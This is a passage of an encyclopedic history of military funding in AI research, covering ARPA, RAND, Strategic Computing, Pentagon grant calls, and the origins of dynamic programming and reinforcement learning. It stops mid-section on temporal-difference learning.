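# Military research lineages in civilian AI methods and AI safety practice

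## How military money reached artificial intelligence

Armed forces, above all those of the United States, paid for much of the early research in artificial intelligence (AI), and several methods now common in civilian laboratories have defense projects in their history. These methods include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial to increase a numerical reward; the benchmarks researchers use to compare their systems; hazard analysis, the systematic search for dangers before an accident happens; and red teaming, in which a group plays the opponent to find weaknesses. A lineage is a documented chain of people, money, methods or words that links a military project to a present practice. Some lineages lead to AI safety, the work of foreseeing and preventing harm from AI systems. People who adopted these tools may also have adopted a military sense of what can go wrong, and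 so may overlook harms that involve no enemy and no accident.

### The agencies

The oldest sponsor is the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which Congress created in 1946 and which gave contracts to university scientists when few other federal bodies did. The Air Force also awarded contracts and, shortly after the Second World War, set up the RAND Corporation, a think tank where mathematicians, economists and programmers worked on Air Force problems. The Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. In 1962 ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office, which became AI's most important sponsor. ARPA and DARPA are the same agency, which has added "Defense" to its name, dropped it and restored it. The intelligence agencies got a counterpart in 2006, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which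 reports to the Director of National Intelligence rather than the Pentagon.

### From Navy contracts to Strategic Computing

AI began as a named field with private funding. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and the foundation gave $7,500. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, also counts Bell Laboratories and IBM among the field's first backers. IBM soon became less enthusiastic, and an internal report of about 1960 advised the company against broad support for AI.

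By then military money had reached most of the leading researchers. Herbert Simon, who taught at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, became a consultant to RAND in 1951 and met the mathematician Allen Newell there. They wrote the Logic Theorist with the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw, and the Air Force paid for almost all of it. Many regard it as the first successful AI program. McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started the AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957 on a spoken agreement with the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they helped supervise his graduate students. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in a university laboratory with Navy funding.

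AI was one of many fields that relied on military money. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the military accounted for about 80 percent of all federal research and development money in the 1950s. IBM earned more in that decade from custom military systems, such as the hardware for the SAGE air defense network, than from its new standard computers. The sums for AI were small by comparison. The civilian alternative, the National Science Foundation (NSF), helped universities buy computers but made few grants for computing research, so researchers who needed a large machine and programmers to run it had few places to apply besides the military.

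ARPA's computing office funded AI on a larger scale. Under its first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, it paid for Project MAC, an MIT program to let many people share one computer. About a third of Project MAC's $2.3 million a year went to AI, with few specific objectives. After McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963, ARPA built up his new laboratory there as a third center alongside MIT and Carnegie, and a larger allocation in 1965 paid for better computers and five team projects. ARPA held no formal competition for this money and asked for no particular deliverables. Newell recalled in 1984 that support of this kind "had not been in our wildest imaginings."

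Congress tightened the terms of military research funding during the Vietnam War, when many Americans worried about the military's influence on universities. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the Pentagon's basic research to work of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. In 1973 another law barred ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs. The National Research Council found that funding for the three big centers hardly fell in this period, though program managers wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. The field also spread well beyond the laboratories with ARPA contracts. The main American association of AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, a period that popular histories often describe as a collapse.

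Defense funding surged again with Strategic Computing, a 1983 DARPA program with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Over that period, the Pentagon's share of the funding for basic research fell from 73 to 59 percent, but it supplied more than 90 percent of the funding for applied research every year. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, then fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

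### Who pays now

Companies now put far more money into AI than the federal government does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. Federal contracts and grants for AI totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, a fourteenth as much. Capital spending on buildings and machines is larger still. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together forecast about $650 billion of it for 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026), and Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026) later put the figure at $725 billion. Most of this money goes into data centers, so a direct comparison with ARPA's research grants would mislead, but the figures do indicate that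 the largest sums are now spent on companies' priorities.

The military share of federal AI research funding depends heavily on what one counts. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House report, estimates this funding at $2,357 million for 2025. DARPA accounts for $324 million, the rest of the Pentagon for $430 million and NSF for $549 million. The table compares these figures with older ones; the shares for the 1980s and 2025 come from adding up the agencies' separate entries.

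| Year | Money counted | Military share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | All federal research and development | about 80% | Communications of the ACM |
| 1984 and 1988 | Federal AI research, basic and applied | 84% | National Research Council |
| 2024 | Federal AI contracts and similar agreements | 74% | Stanford HAI |
| 2024 | Federal AI grants | 2% | Stanford HAI |
| 2025 | Federal AI research budgets (estimate) | 32% | National Science and Technology Council |

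Contracts mostly buy goods and services, while grants mostly support research at universities and similar institutions. The Pentagon therefore dominates federal AI contracts but awards little of the grant money. Its share of grants and contracts combined is only about 12 percent in Stanford's data for 2024, well below the 32 percent in the White House estimate for 2025. Much of the gap seems to come from medicine. Stanford counted about $2.1 billion in AI grants from the Department of Health and Human Services in 2024, while the White House tables list roughly $410 million in AI research funding for that department's agencies in the same year. IARPA takes part in the White House program but has no line in its budget tables, so the combined share of defense and intelligence is probably somewhat higher than 32 percent.

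The Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, wants to spend far more. According to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025), its fiscal 2026 request was the first with a dedicated line for AI and autonomy, at $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones. For fiscal 2027, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46.0 billion for AI computing infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drones and other autonomous systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) puts total AI-related investments at $58.5 billion, which also covers joint command and control, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. The two years' totals cover different things, since most of the 2026 line is for drones.

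These amounts are all requests. *FY2027 Defense Budget* (Congressional Research Service, 2026, updated in September) puts the Pentagon's entire request for research, development and testing at $343.7 billion. At the time of the report, Congress had passed neither the authorization nor the appropriations act for the year. If Congress grants the AI money, most of it will go to computers and their operation. The Pentagon would then be a very large customer of an industry that has other customers, whereas in 1965 ARPA funded a field that had almost no other source of money.

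### Four channels of influence

A sponsor can affect a field through its money, the way it frames problems, the tests it sets, and the people who keep using its vocabulary when they change jobs. These four influences often occur together, but not always, and each requires its own kind of evidence.

Money determines which projects happen and how many students a laboratory can train. Budgets and contracts document it well, but they reveal little about the content of the work. For the Logic Theorist, the Air Force paid for the researchers' time, the programmer and the computer. There was nothing obviously military about the program's task, which was to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell.

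A problem framing is the way a task is stated, which determines what counts as success or failure. The Stanford Research Institute opened an AI center in 1966 to develop "automatons capable of gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment." This describes a scout, which succeeds by moving around and reporting back, and a loss of privacy for the people it observes would not count as a failure. Yet the center's robot, Shakey, led to a general planning method and to work on machine vision that suit a warehouse as well as a battlefield. So even a plainly military framing does not necessarily carry over into the techniques that come out of it. Showing that it did would require finding the old definition of success still in use.

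Military funding can influence researchers who never received it, through the tests it supports. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) reports that the agency's program managers usually work out a technical challenge and a performance target with the research community, then leave the method to the researchers. Once such a target becomes the accepted measure of progress, outsiders adopt it too, as AT&T and Cambridge University did when they joined DARPA's yearly speech recognition evaluations. A scoring rule that later researchers kept after the program ended would be evidence of this influence.

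Careers are the hardest channel to trace. Licklider had been on the MIT faculty and worked for the defense contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman before he joined ARPA. He later returned to MIT to run the ARPA-funded Project MAC, then went back to ARPA for a second term as director of the computing office. He held that AI was central to ARPA's mission because advanced command-and-control systems would need it. His career gave him many chances to spread military terms and assumptions among civilian colleagues, but that is weak evidence that he did. Shared terms are also weak evidence, because two communities can arrive at the same word independently or use it to mean different things. A convincing case needs a dated text, or a named person who used the idea in both military and civilian work.

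### Origin and bias

Even a well-documented military origin does not show that a method is biased, partly because such origins are so common. If the armed forces supplied four-fifths of federal research money in the 1950s, then almost any American technology that dates from that decade will have had military funding somewhere in its history. ARPA's computing office also supported computer graphics, time-sharing and the work that led to the Internet. A background shared by nearly every branch of computing cannot by itself explain why researchers in one branch neglect a particular failure.

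One account makes AI's origins less military than the budgets suggest. In *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, written for the Association of American Universities, Archana Pyati argues that AI's founding ideas came from curiosity-driven university research with no immediate battlefield purpose. Her examples include backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, whose developers she says had support from the Defense Department and civilian agencies. The association represents research universities and has an interest in this account, and historians disagree about how far sponsors steered the work. Even if Pyati is right, a civilian origin does not rule out bias either, because an idea with no military purpose at the start can acquire a military framing later, when a sponsor chooses the tasks on which researchers develop and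 test it.

A charge of bias must concern a specific way in which a system goes wrong, and that failure must get less attention than its harm warrants. An identifiable channel must connect the neglect to the military origin, and people would have to have noticed the failure had the origin been different. The last condition is the hardest to establish because nobody can rerun the history of AI with another sponsor. One could instead look at a neighboring field that faced a similar failure without the military past, or at whether attention shifted when the sponsors changed, as they did after 1973 and again when companies took over. A document in which someone sets a failure aside for a reason inherited from defense work would be better evidence than either comparison.

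Suppose the testers of a language model search hard for ways an attacker could extract instructions for a weapon, but seldom check whether the model's news summaries slightly shift the opinions of millions of readers. The shift in opinion is a diffuse harm, meaning one that builds up slowly or spreads over many people without a single attack or accident. Red teaming's military past could explain the neglect, because red teams imitate an opponent looking for a way in, and a slow shift in opinion has no opponent behind it. But a successful attack is also much easier to detect. Testers can confirm one within minutes, while measuring a small shift in opinion takes a large sample and perhaps months. If testers with no connection to defense methods neglected the same harm, the difficulty of measurement would be the better explanation.

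The interests of the companies now funding AI safety work are another possible reason that a failure goes unnoticed in 2026, and at least as plausible a reason as anything ARPA wanted sixty years ago. A company that pays for most of its own safety work has reasons to look for some failures before others, such as legal liability, embarrassment in the press and the wishes of large customers. In the 1960s, a critic who suspected that money was shaping AI research had essentially one sponsor to examine.

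## What the Pentagon asked for and what researchers did

Historians have argued since the 1980s over whether military money changed what American scientists worked on, starting with physics. The armed forces supplied 96 percent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, according to figures from the historian Paul Forman that Kaiser (2020) presents in an MIT lecture from *Physics in the 20th Century*. In 1987 Forman went further, arguing that defense agencies drew the field toward techniques and devices with military uses while physicists went on thinking of themselves as independent. He called such effects "distorting." Nearly a quarter-century after the Soviet Union collapsed, an essayist in the online magazine Berfrois reported that historians of science were still exchanging sharp remarks over the word.

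Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, replied to Forman in *Cold war and hot physics* in 1990. He too described defense agencies as the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but he added that civilian scientists became deeply involved in advising the government on technology. If physicists helped the armed forces decide what they wanted, the picture of an outside patron pulling physics off course is too simple. "Distorting" also implies an undistorted physics, which nobody can observe. These objections still allow a weaker version of Forman's claim, that physics could have grown in several respectable directions and military money made some of them more likely than others.

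Paul Edwards made a related case about computing in *The Closed World* (1996), arguing that ARPA's influence made AI part of a hopeless effort to enclose the United States in a protective bubble of high technology. He traced Licklider's plans for interactive computing, in which a person works with the machine directly, to the military's concern with command and control. He also argued that psychologists had come to describe people as information-processing machines, which made it easy to think of an officer as one component of a larger system. Edwards was writing about language and assumptions that sponsors and scientists shared, which didn't require anyone at ARPA to tell researchers what to do. His argument explains why ARPA thought AI was worth funding better than it explains what happened in laboratories once the money arrived.

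Thomas Haigh takes a more forgiving view in his Communications of the ACM article. He calls AI's founders "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a small share of the abundant Cold War money to "their quirky obsessions." Much of his evidence concerns the founders' attitudes. Minsky maintained that Defense Department money did less intellectual damage than money from the Commerce or Education Departments would have. McCarthy, who grew up in a communist household, visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT partly at military expense, wrote that if AI was the military's servant, it had "a wildly indulgent master."

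The military could still have influenced the field even if researchers were indifferent to its aims. A sponsor doesn't need to give orders if it picks researchers whose obsessions already suit it. Haigh allows for something like this when he says that AI benefited from a faith in abstraction and modeling that the scientific and political elites of the time shared. His examples do, however, count against the idea that ARPA supervised its researchers closely.

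### Who wrote the military justifications

Edward Feigenbaum, who worked at Stanford from 1965 and built expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, gave the most direct testimony on supervision. Aspray (1989), in *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum*, asked him whether ARPA's managers had taken part in writing his proposals. Feigenbaum said they commented on drafts and might help a text get past their own front office, but the technical content was "all ours." Proposals briefly stated what seemed important and roughly how the group would approach it. Nobody objected if he decided halfway through the year that a different problem was more interesting. Licklider once told him that he was asking for half as much money as he needed.

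To meet the Mansfield Amendment's requirement of military usefulness, researchers at first tried to describe the military relevance of their work themselves. They knew almost nothing about the military, and the agency's staff found the results silly. The staff then wrote the justifications and attached them to the proposals sent to the front office. Stanford's copies did not contain these passages, and the researchers never saw them. Students later obtained the full versions under the Freedom of Information Act and brought them to campus as proof of what McCarthy was working on. According to Feigenbaum, McCarthy said he had never heard of it.

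This story shows a risk in studying military influence through documents. A historian with only the agency's files would find a military purpose attached to the Stanford work and might well conclude that this purpose had guided the research.

Feigenbaum was recalling events from about twenty years earlier, and he warned Aspray that his memory of the details had faded. He also belonged to the group that ARPA favored, and he acknowledged that outsiders complained that the way to join it was to have studied with someone like Newell, Simon or Minsky. His account is good evidence that an established researcher could choose his own problems in those years, but it cannot show what became of people whom ARPA never approached, or whether they would have built a different field.

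The agency did sometimes ask for results. Around 1970 its director, Steve Lukasik, asked what AI had done for him lately, and Feigenbaum helped assemble a thick document in reply. Feigenbaum thought the most persuasive example in it was his own program Dendral, which interpreted the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument chemists use to identify molecules. Lukasik later told the agency's researchers that he saw AI as a long-term investment, unlike the usual project that ended after five years. *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the Good Science Project's history of three later DARPA projects, helps explain why a chemistry program satisfied a military sponsor. It reports that in the 1960s the computing office often believed that what was good for the nation would be good for the agency.

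Civilian money could come with more supervision than military money. Over the years, the National Institutes of Health supported Feigenbaum's group even more generously than ARPA did, but its outside reviewers had real power, and each renewal took him about half a year of work.

ARPA's informality ended in the 1980s, when new contracting rules required agencies to publish a notice for any purchase above $10,000 and wait thirty days before negotiating, according to the Good Science Project. A program manager could no longer simply call on a promising researcher and agree on a project. DARPA's largest AI effort of the decade began just as these rules were introduced.

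### Strategic Computing and its three machines

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a program with two incompatible plans. Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, wanted to pay for better chips, computers and AI software and see what uses emerged. His superior, DARPA's director Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for recognizable military products. The book does not promote DARPA, which commissioned it but withdrew support before it was finished. Roland and Shiman never obtained full access to the agency's records.

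Kahn's draft of May 1983 assigned $130.5 million of a $689 million first phase to military applications, but Cooper was still dissatisfied. While Kahn was in the hospital that September, Cooper had the computer scientist Lynn Conway rewrite the plan. The October version reversed Kahn's logic. The applications would determine what the software had to do, the software would determine what computers were needed, and the computers would determine what chips were needed.

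The applications came partly from bargaining. Kahn had proposed an unmanned submarine, but the Navy already had secret research on underwater navigation, so he reluctantly accepted a land vehicle for the Army. That gave each of the three services one project. Kahn had decided which research he wanted to fund before anyone settled which military tasks would justify it, which matters for the question of who steered the research.

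| Application | Service | What it was to do | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | Cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h without a driver, inspect a target and report back | Reached 20 km/h on a road in 1987 and did some driving across country; DARPA canceled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | Help a pilot plan missions, assess threats, choose tactics and monitor the aircraft, partly through speech | Some useful components; DARPA canceled it before it became the promised assistant |
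| Battle Management | Navy | Track friendly and enemy forces, propose strikes, simulate their outcomes and draft operations plans | Two expert systems that helped the Navy with planning and analysis |

Managers judged progress on the land vehicle by public demonstrations on fixed dates. Clinton Kelly, who ran the applications, asked computer vision researchers what they could achieve and by when, then added about 20 percent to their figures. When they protested, he settled for somewhat less. The first demonstration took place in May 1985 near Denver, where the contractor Martin Marietta had built the vehicle. The vehicle followed 1,016 meters of paved road in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. The rules allowed it to drive without vision for up to a quarter of the distance, and it used vision to steer for 870 meters.

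Shadows, dirt on the pavement and low autumn sun all confused the vision system, and no single method of finding the road worked everywhere. Because another demonstration was always a few months off, Martin Marietta's engineers chose cautious methods that would pass. One program treated the ground as perfectly flat. Another, for avoiding obstacles, worked only on roads, so its developers could not test it in a parking lot. The team ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration, which left little time for the university researchers who were supposed to try out riskier ideas on the vehicle.

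Those researchers objected. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon feared that engineering and demonstrations would displace the program's scientific goals, and his university built its own test vehicle, Navlab, with money from Kahn's former office. In November 1987 Thorpe's colleague Takeo Kanade told DARPA that the Denver project was "too much demo-driven." The agency dropped the milestones and offered the Denver vehicle to university researchers as a test bed, but few accepted. The Army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that a huge, slow, white vehicle would make an easy target. A later Navlab reached 62 miles per hour on the highway using neural networks, a technique that Strategic Computing had not emphasized much.

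This is the program's clearest case of a sponsor changing technical work, and the change came through a test. The test changed the contractor's software much more than the academics' research, because the academics had a second vehicle and other DARPA money. The shortcuts did not come from anything specific to war. A car company that announced public demonstrations every six months might well have produced software built on the assumption that the ground was flat.

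The Navy's project went better, largely because the people who would use it tested each version. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, an expert system tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped assign them. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes what took the staff about fifteen hours. Carnegie Mellon also worked on a system to assess threats to a carrier group, which the Navy tried aboard the *Carl Vinson*. The university's researchers had no security clearances and did not want them, so they designed the system around invented data. Navy staff added the classified facts when they received each version and removed them before sending it back. This was clearly military work, but the arrangement kept the researchers from seeing in detail what the system was for.

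The Air Force guided the Pilot's Associate through its own laboratory and a panel of experienced flight crews. DARPA split the development between two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell. The companies paid half the cost because they hoped to gain an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter. Anyone studying influence only through DARPA's instructions would miss this commercial motive.

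Outside the three machines, the standard for judging work changed with the managers. Kahn's draft had set numerical targets, such as a speech system that understood 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a very noisy place like a cockpit. DARPA also ran scored contests in speech recognition. Stephen Squires, who managed the computer designs, gave small sums to new ideas and more to those that still worked when scaled up. After budget cuts in 1986, he protected the prototype machines and cut the rest of his program by 86 percent. Jack Schwartz, who ran the computing office from 1987, doubted that anyone could direct so broad an advance in technology. He preferred to "ride the wave," which meant funding work that was making progress and withdrawing money from expert systems that were not.

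By the late 1980s DARPA had turned from machine intelligence to very fast computers for numerical work. It let Strategic Computing lapse in June 1993 after spending almost exactly the planned $1 billion, and Congress never asked for an accounting. Roland and Shiman conclude that the program went where the technology allowed. Speech and language systems met or exceeded their targets, while vision and general-purpose expert systems, on which the applications depended, fell short. Their history supports the view that DARPA could expand a line of research by funding it, but counts against Cooper's theory that naming a military product was enough to produce the science it needed.

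### What the grant calls asked for

For more recent years, the fullest evidence is the Pentagon's written requests for research. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, started with 46,175 solicitations (published calls for research proposals) from the federal website grants.gov. They kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, and then only the PDFs, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

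The researchers could not read all of these closely, so they used three computer methods to choose which ones to study. A database let them search for words and filter the results by agency and date. A clustering program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, often just the year, which revealed programs that the Pentagon reissued regularly. A topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, sorted passages into 40 themes. The researchers chose 40 because the themes were too broad with fewer and too narrow to recognize with more. They present the results as indicative readings and do not estimate how common any pattern is.

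Their close reading covered three recurring programs that the Pentagon labels basic research, along with DARPA calls about AI on the battlefield. They argue that the label makes it easier for academics to think of their work as unconnected to war. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship defines basic research as having no specific application in mind, but requires it to relate to long-term national security needs. It also lists training students for the defense workforce among its aims. An Army call aimed at historically Black colleges suggests that research on laser sensing could help direct artillery. The DARPA calls are more explicit, and one from 2019 asks for technologies that give the military "increased lethality."

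Calls for research repeatedly praised a method's successes and then pointed out a weakness that more research must fix, a pattern Widder and colleagues label "one small problem." A 2011 call noted that game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, described "emotionless geniuses" rather than ordinary people. A 2021 call credited reinforcement learning with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on practical problems. The Air Force had once supported Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's development of that method. The pattern lets an agency defend research it has already funded while directing the next round of work toward military conditions.

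The battlefield calls show more clearly how a sponsor can define success. In 2010 DARPA's Mind's Eye program sought a camera that could recognize actions such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, learn what was ordinary in a scene, and send an alert when something was not. A missed intruder would count as an error, but privacy would not affect the score, just as it had not in the brief that produced Shakey. This supports the claim that calls can carry a military framing of a problem into research proposals, but it does not establish whether that framing survived in the finished work.

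Pentagon funding calls did not at first give deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, their usual praise. Calls from 2017 and 2018 criticized its "crippling fragility," and one implied that it needed too much data to be practical for controlling military systems. Several calls forbade applicants to use it. The calls became more favorable from about 2020. One that year cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads, although such cars were still in limited trials. It still conceded that tiny disturbances could easily defeat deep learning. By 2024, the Bush fellowship call stressed AI's importance to applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science.

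The calls did not all change position at the same time, since another call from 2017 had already named deep learning as an approach for analyzing networks. But universities and companies had been adopting deep learning for years while these calls were still warning against it, so it is hard to argue that the Pentagon led the field toward its main method. The study does not rule out that other defense offices turned to deep learning sooner.

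Widder and colleagues found the same lag elsewhere, with techniques appearing in the calls shortly after they became prominent in academic work. The leading theme shifted from control theory to network science and then to AI. In one social science program, a phrase about "belief formation" became "belief propagation," the name of an algorithm popular at the time. They therefore describe a "mutual enlistment," in which academics adopt military purposes to win grants and the military adopts popular academic topics when it writes the calls. Kevles had earlier found that physicists and the government influenced each other in a similar way.

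A call for proposals shows what an agency hoped to buy, but not which proposals won or what the winners did with the money. The researchers suggest a companion study of awarded contracts. Feigenbaum's experience supports doing one, because he and his colleagues worked for years under military justifications they had never read. Modern applicants read the calls, but they may still treat the military paragraphs as a formality.

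The study also lacks a civilian comparison. The National Science Foundation has no more reason than the Pentagon to pay for a solved problem, so its calls presumably also describe a method's strengths and then list its weaknesses. Military calls would then differ in which weaknesses they list. Researchers could test this by matching defense and civilian calls on the same technique from the same year and checking whether the papers that followed from each aimed to fix different weaknesses.

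## Reinforcement learning and the goal given to a machine

The Air Force funded two research projects that later became parts of reinforcement learning. At RAND in the early 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out how to choose a series of actions when each one changes the options for the next. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, starting in 1977, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton examined an Air Force scientist's theory that brain cells seek pleasure. Both projects were about making a number as large as possible, and someone has to decide what that number measures. If it measures the wrong thing, a machine can succeed at its task and still do what nobody wanted, which AI researchers call reward misspecification. This flaw might stem from the method's history of military funding.

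### Bellman's decisions in stages

Bellman was tenured at Stanford and increasingly interested in number theory when he spent the summer of 1949 consulting at RAND. He asked a colleague, Ed Paxson, what RAND was interested in, and Paxson suggested multistage decision processes. Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* reprints Bellman's account of what followed.

Paxson led RAND's study of strategic bombing, which had to work out how components such as decoys would contribute to a whole attack. *RAND Corporation*, a history from the operations research society INFORMS, lists that study as one of the main reasons Bellman developed his theory. In *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing* (2007), the economist Judy Klein stresses nuclear weapons, writing that Bellman's first problems concerned bombing strategy and how to divide scarce fissile material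 among atomic bombs.

One of these problems became a story about gold. Bellman and Lehman, in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, imagine an owner with two mines and a single mining machine. Anaconda holds an amount x of gold and Bonanza holds y. A trip to Anaconda succeeds with probability p₁ and brings out a fraction r₁ of the gold there. If it fails, the machine breaks for good and the mining is over. Bonanza has its own probability p₂ and fraction r₂. If f(x, y) is the most gold the owner can expect in total, then

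f(x, y) = max { p₁[r₁x + f((1 − r₁)x, y)], p₂[r₂y + f(x, (1 − r₂)y)] }

Bellman said the equation came out of "multi-strike analysis," so the machine presumably stands for a bomber that may not return, and the mines for targets. He was intrigued that the answer was easier to state as a decision than as a formula for f. For each mine, the owner divides the gold expected from the next trip by the chance of losing the machine, then sends the machine to the mine with the larger result. Suppose a trip to Anaconda yields 30 units on average with a 10 percent risk, and a trip to Bonanza yields 40 with a 20 percent risk. The results are 300 and 200, so the machine should go to Anaconda first, even though a single trip to Bonanza yields more on average.

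Bellman called a rule of this kind a policy. It tells the decision-maker what to do in whatever situation arises, which suited the Air Force because, as Klein points out, it wanted rules of action. The general relation behind such problems is now known as the Bellman equation. In modern notation it reads

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here s is the present situation, a is an action, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking it. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to a new situation s′, and the sum covers every situation that might follow. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a situation is the highest total that any action can give, counting its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next situation. If the value of each later situation is known, a long chain of decisions can be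 treated as a series of one-step choices.

The equation rests on what Bellman called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision was, the remaining ones must be the best possible from the situation it produced. When his colleague Oliver Gross complained that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman agreed and added that it was not even precise.

### A name to hide the mathematics

Bellman later told a famous story about why he named his method dynamic programming. In the autumn of 1950, he said, he needed a name that would hide from the Air Force that he was doing mathematics at RAND. The Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, had a "pathological fear and hatred" of the word "research," and Bellman assumed he disliked "mathematical" too. So he chose a name that he thought not even a congressman could object to. "Programming" suggested planning, and "dynamic" had a precise meaning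 in physics and, he thought, was impossible to use as an insult.

The dates in Bellman's story do not fit. George Marshall was Secretary of Defense in the autumn of 1950, and Wilson did not take office until January 1953. The name may be later than 1950, since Klein quotes a description of the method from 1951 and says it still had no name then. But it came before Wilson's term, because Bellman published a paper with "dynamic programming" in its title in 1952. Bellman wrote his autobiography some thirty years after these events and may have attached a real worry about sponsors to a later, more colorful official. The story is therefore poor evidence about Wilson, but it resembles the case of the ARPA projects at Stanford, whose official descriptions also differed from what the researchers were doing.

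Some parts of the method owe more to the military than others. Klein argues that the Air Force's needs led Bellman to think like an economist, because planners had to divide scarce resources without market prices. But she also describes Pierre Massé, a French hydroelectric engineer who independently reached a similar calculation during the Second World War. Massé had to decide how much water to release from mountain reservoirs each month so that France would burn as little scarce coal as possible, now and later. His rule was to release more water whenever using it today was worth more than the expected benefit of keeping it. The war made coal scarce, but any electricity company might face the same kind of problem.

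Bellman knew that his mathematics was not specific to weapons. The RAND summary of *On the Optimal Use of Guided Missiles* (Bellman, 1956), which deals with assigning missiles to targets, recommends the same technique for allocating resources "both economic and military." RAND gave him the problem, a salary and colleagues, and he gave up a secure career at Stanford to stay at RAND. Without RAND, the general theory might have come later, or in pieces from several people, but Massé's work on reservoirs suggests that it would probably still have come.

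### Neurons that seek pleasure

Harry Klopf, a senior scientist at the Air Force's Wright Laboratory in Ohio, argued that an organism's overriding aim is to maximize certain quantities related to pleasure. He coined the word "heterostasis" for the state in which these quantities are at their highest. Physiologists commonly held that living things try to maintain homeostasis, a state in which conditions such as body temperature stay within narrow limits, but Klopf thought this was only a means to heterostasis. He applied the idea of heterostasis to single brain cells, proposing that each neuron changes its connections to get more of something like pleasure and less of something like pain.

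The Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid three professors at Amherst to find out whether the theory had merit. They hired Barto in 1977, and Sutton, who had a psychology degree from Stanford, joined him soon after. In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Barto recalls that the only "deliverables" were annual reports and a final report. He felt no pressure to publish, and the professors left him and Sutton almost entirely alone. According to UMass Amherst, the Air Force nicknamed the resulting document "the yellow report." The National Science Foundation later supported the work on similar terms.

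Barto was arguing for federal funding of basic research, so he had reason to stress how free he had been. Still, a sponsor that asks only for reports has little means of imposing a military task. The Air Force supplied more than money, because its own scientist, Klopf, developed the theory and the contract set the research question. Nothing in the theory concerned war. Klopf probably did more than anyone else to revive trial-and-error learning within AI, and Barto and Sutton might never have taken it up without him.

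Not all of the theory survived their examination, but it led them to notice that most machine learning research had lost sight of learning from evaluation. In supervised learning, the usual approach, a system compares its answer with a correct one and reduces the error. Klopf's neurons had no correct answer to copy and received only an evaluation. Barto's article compares this to a website that reports what percentage of critics liked a film. The filmmaker can see from the score how well the film did, but not what would have made it better, and has to try something else and see whether the score rises.

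Earlier researchers had often confused learning by trial and error with learning from known answers. In 1960, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff described their system, which corrected its errors against known answers, as a boss looking for a better worker by trial and error. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says trial-and-error learning had nearly disappeared from AI partly because researchers thought they were already studying it.

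The idea was much older than the Air Force. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, which holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a given situation if satisfaction follows, and less likely if discomfort follows. By the 1930s, inventors were building mechanical rats that learned mazes. Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a computer in 1948, and at IBM in the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against itself.

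### Learning from a change of prediction

A reward often arrives long after the actions that earned it. A checkers player may win on the fortieth move because of a good decision on the twelfth, but the result alone does not show which moves deserve credit. Sutton addressed this problem with temporal-difference learning, which he developed in his 1984 dissertation. The system predicts the reward still to come from each situation and corrects each prediction using the one that follows it.

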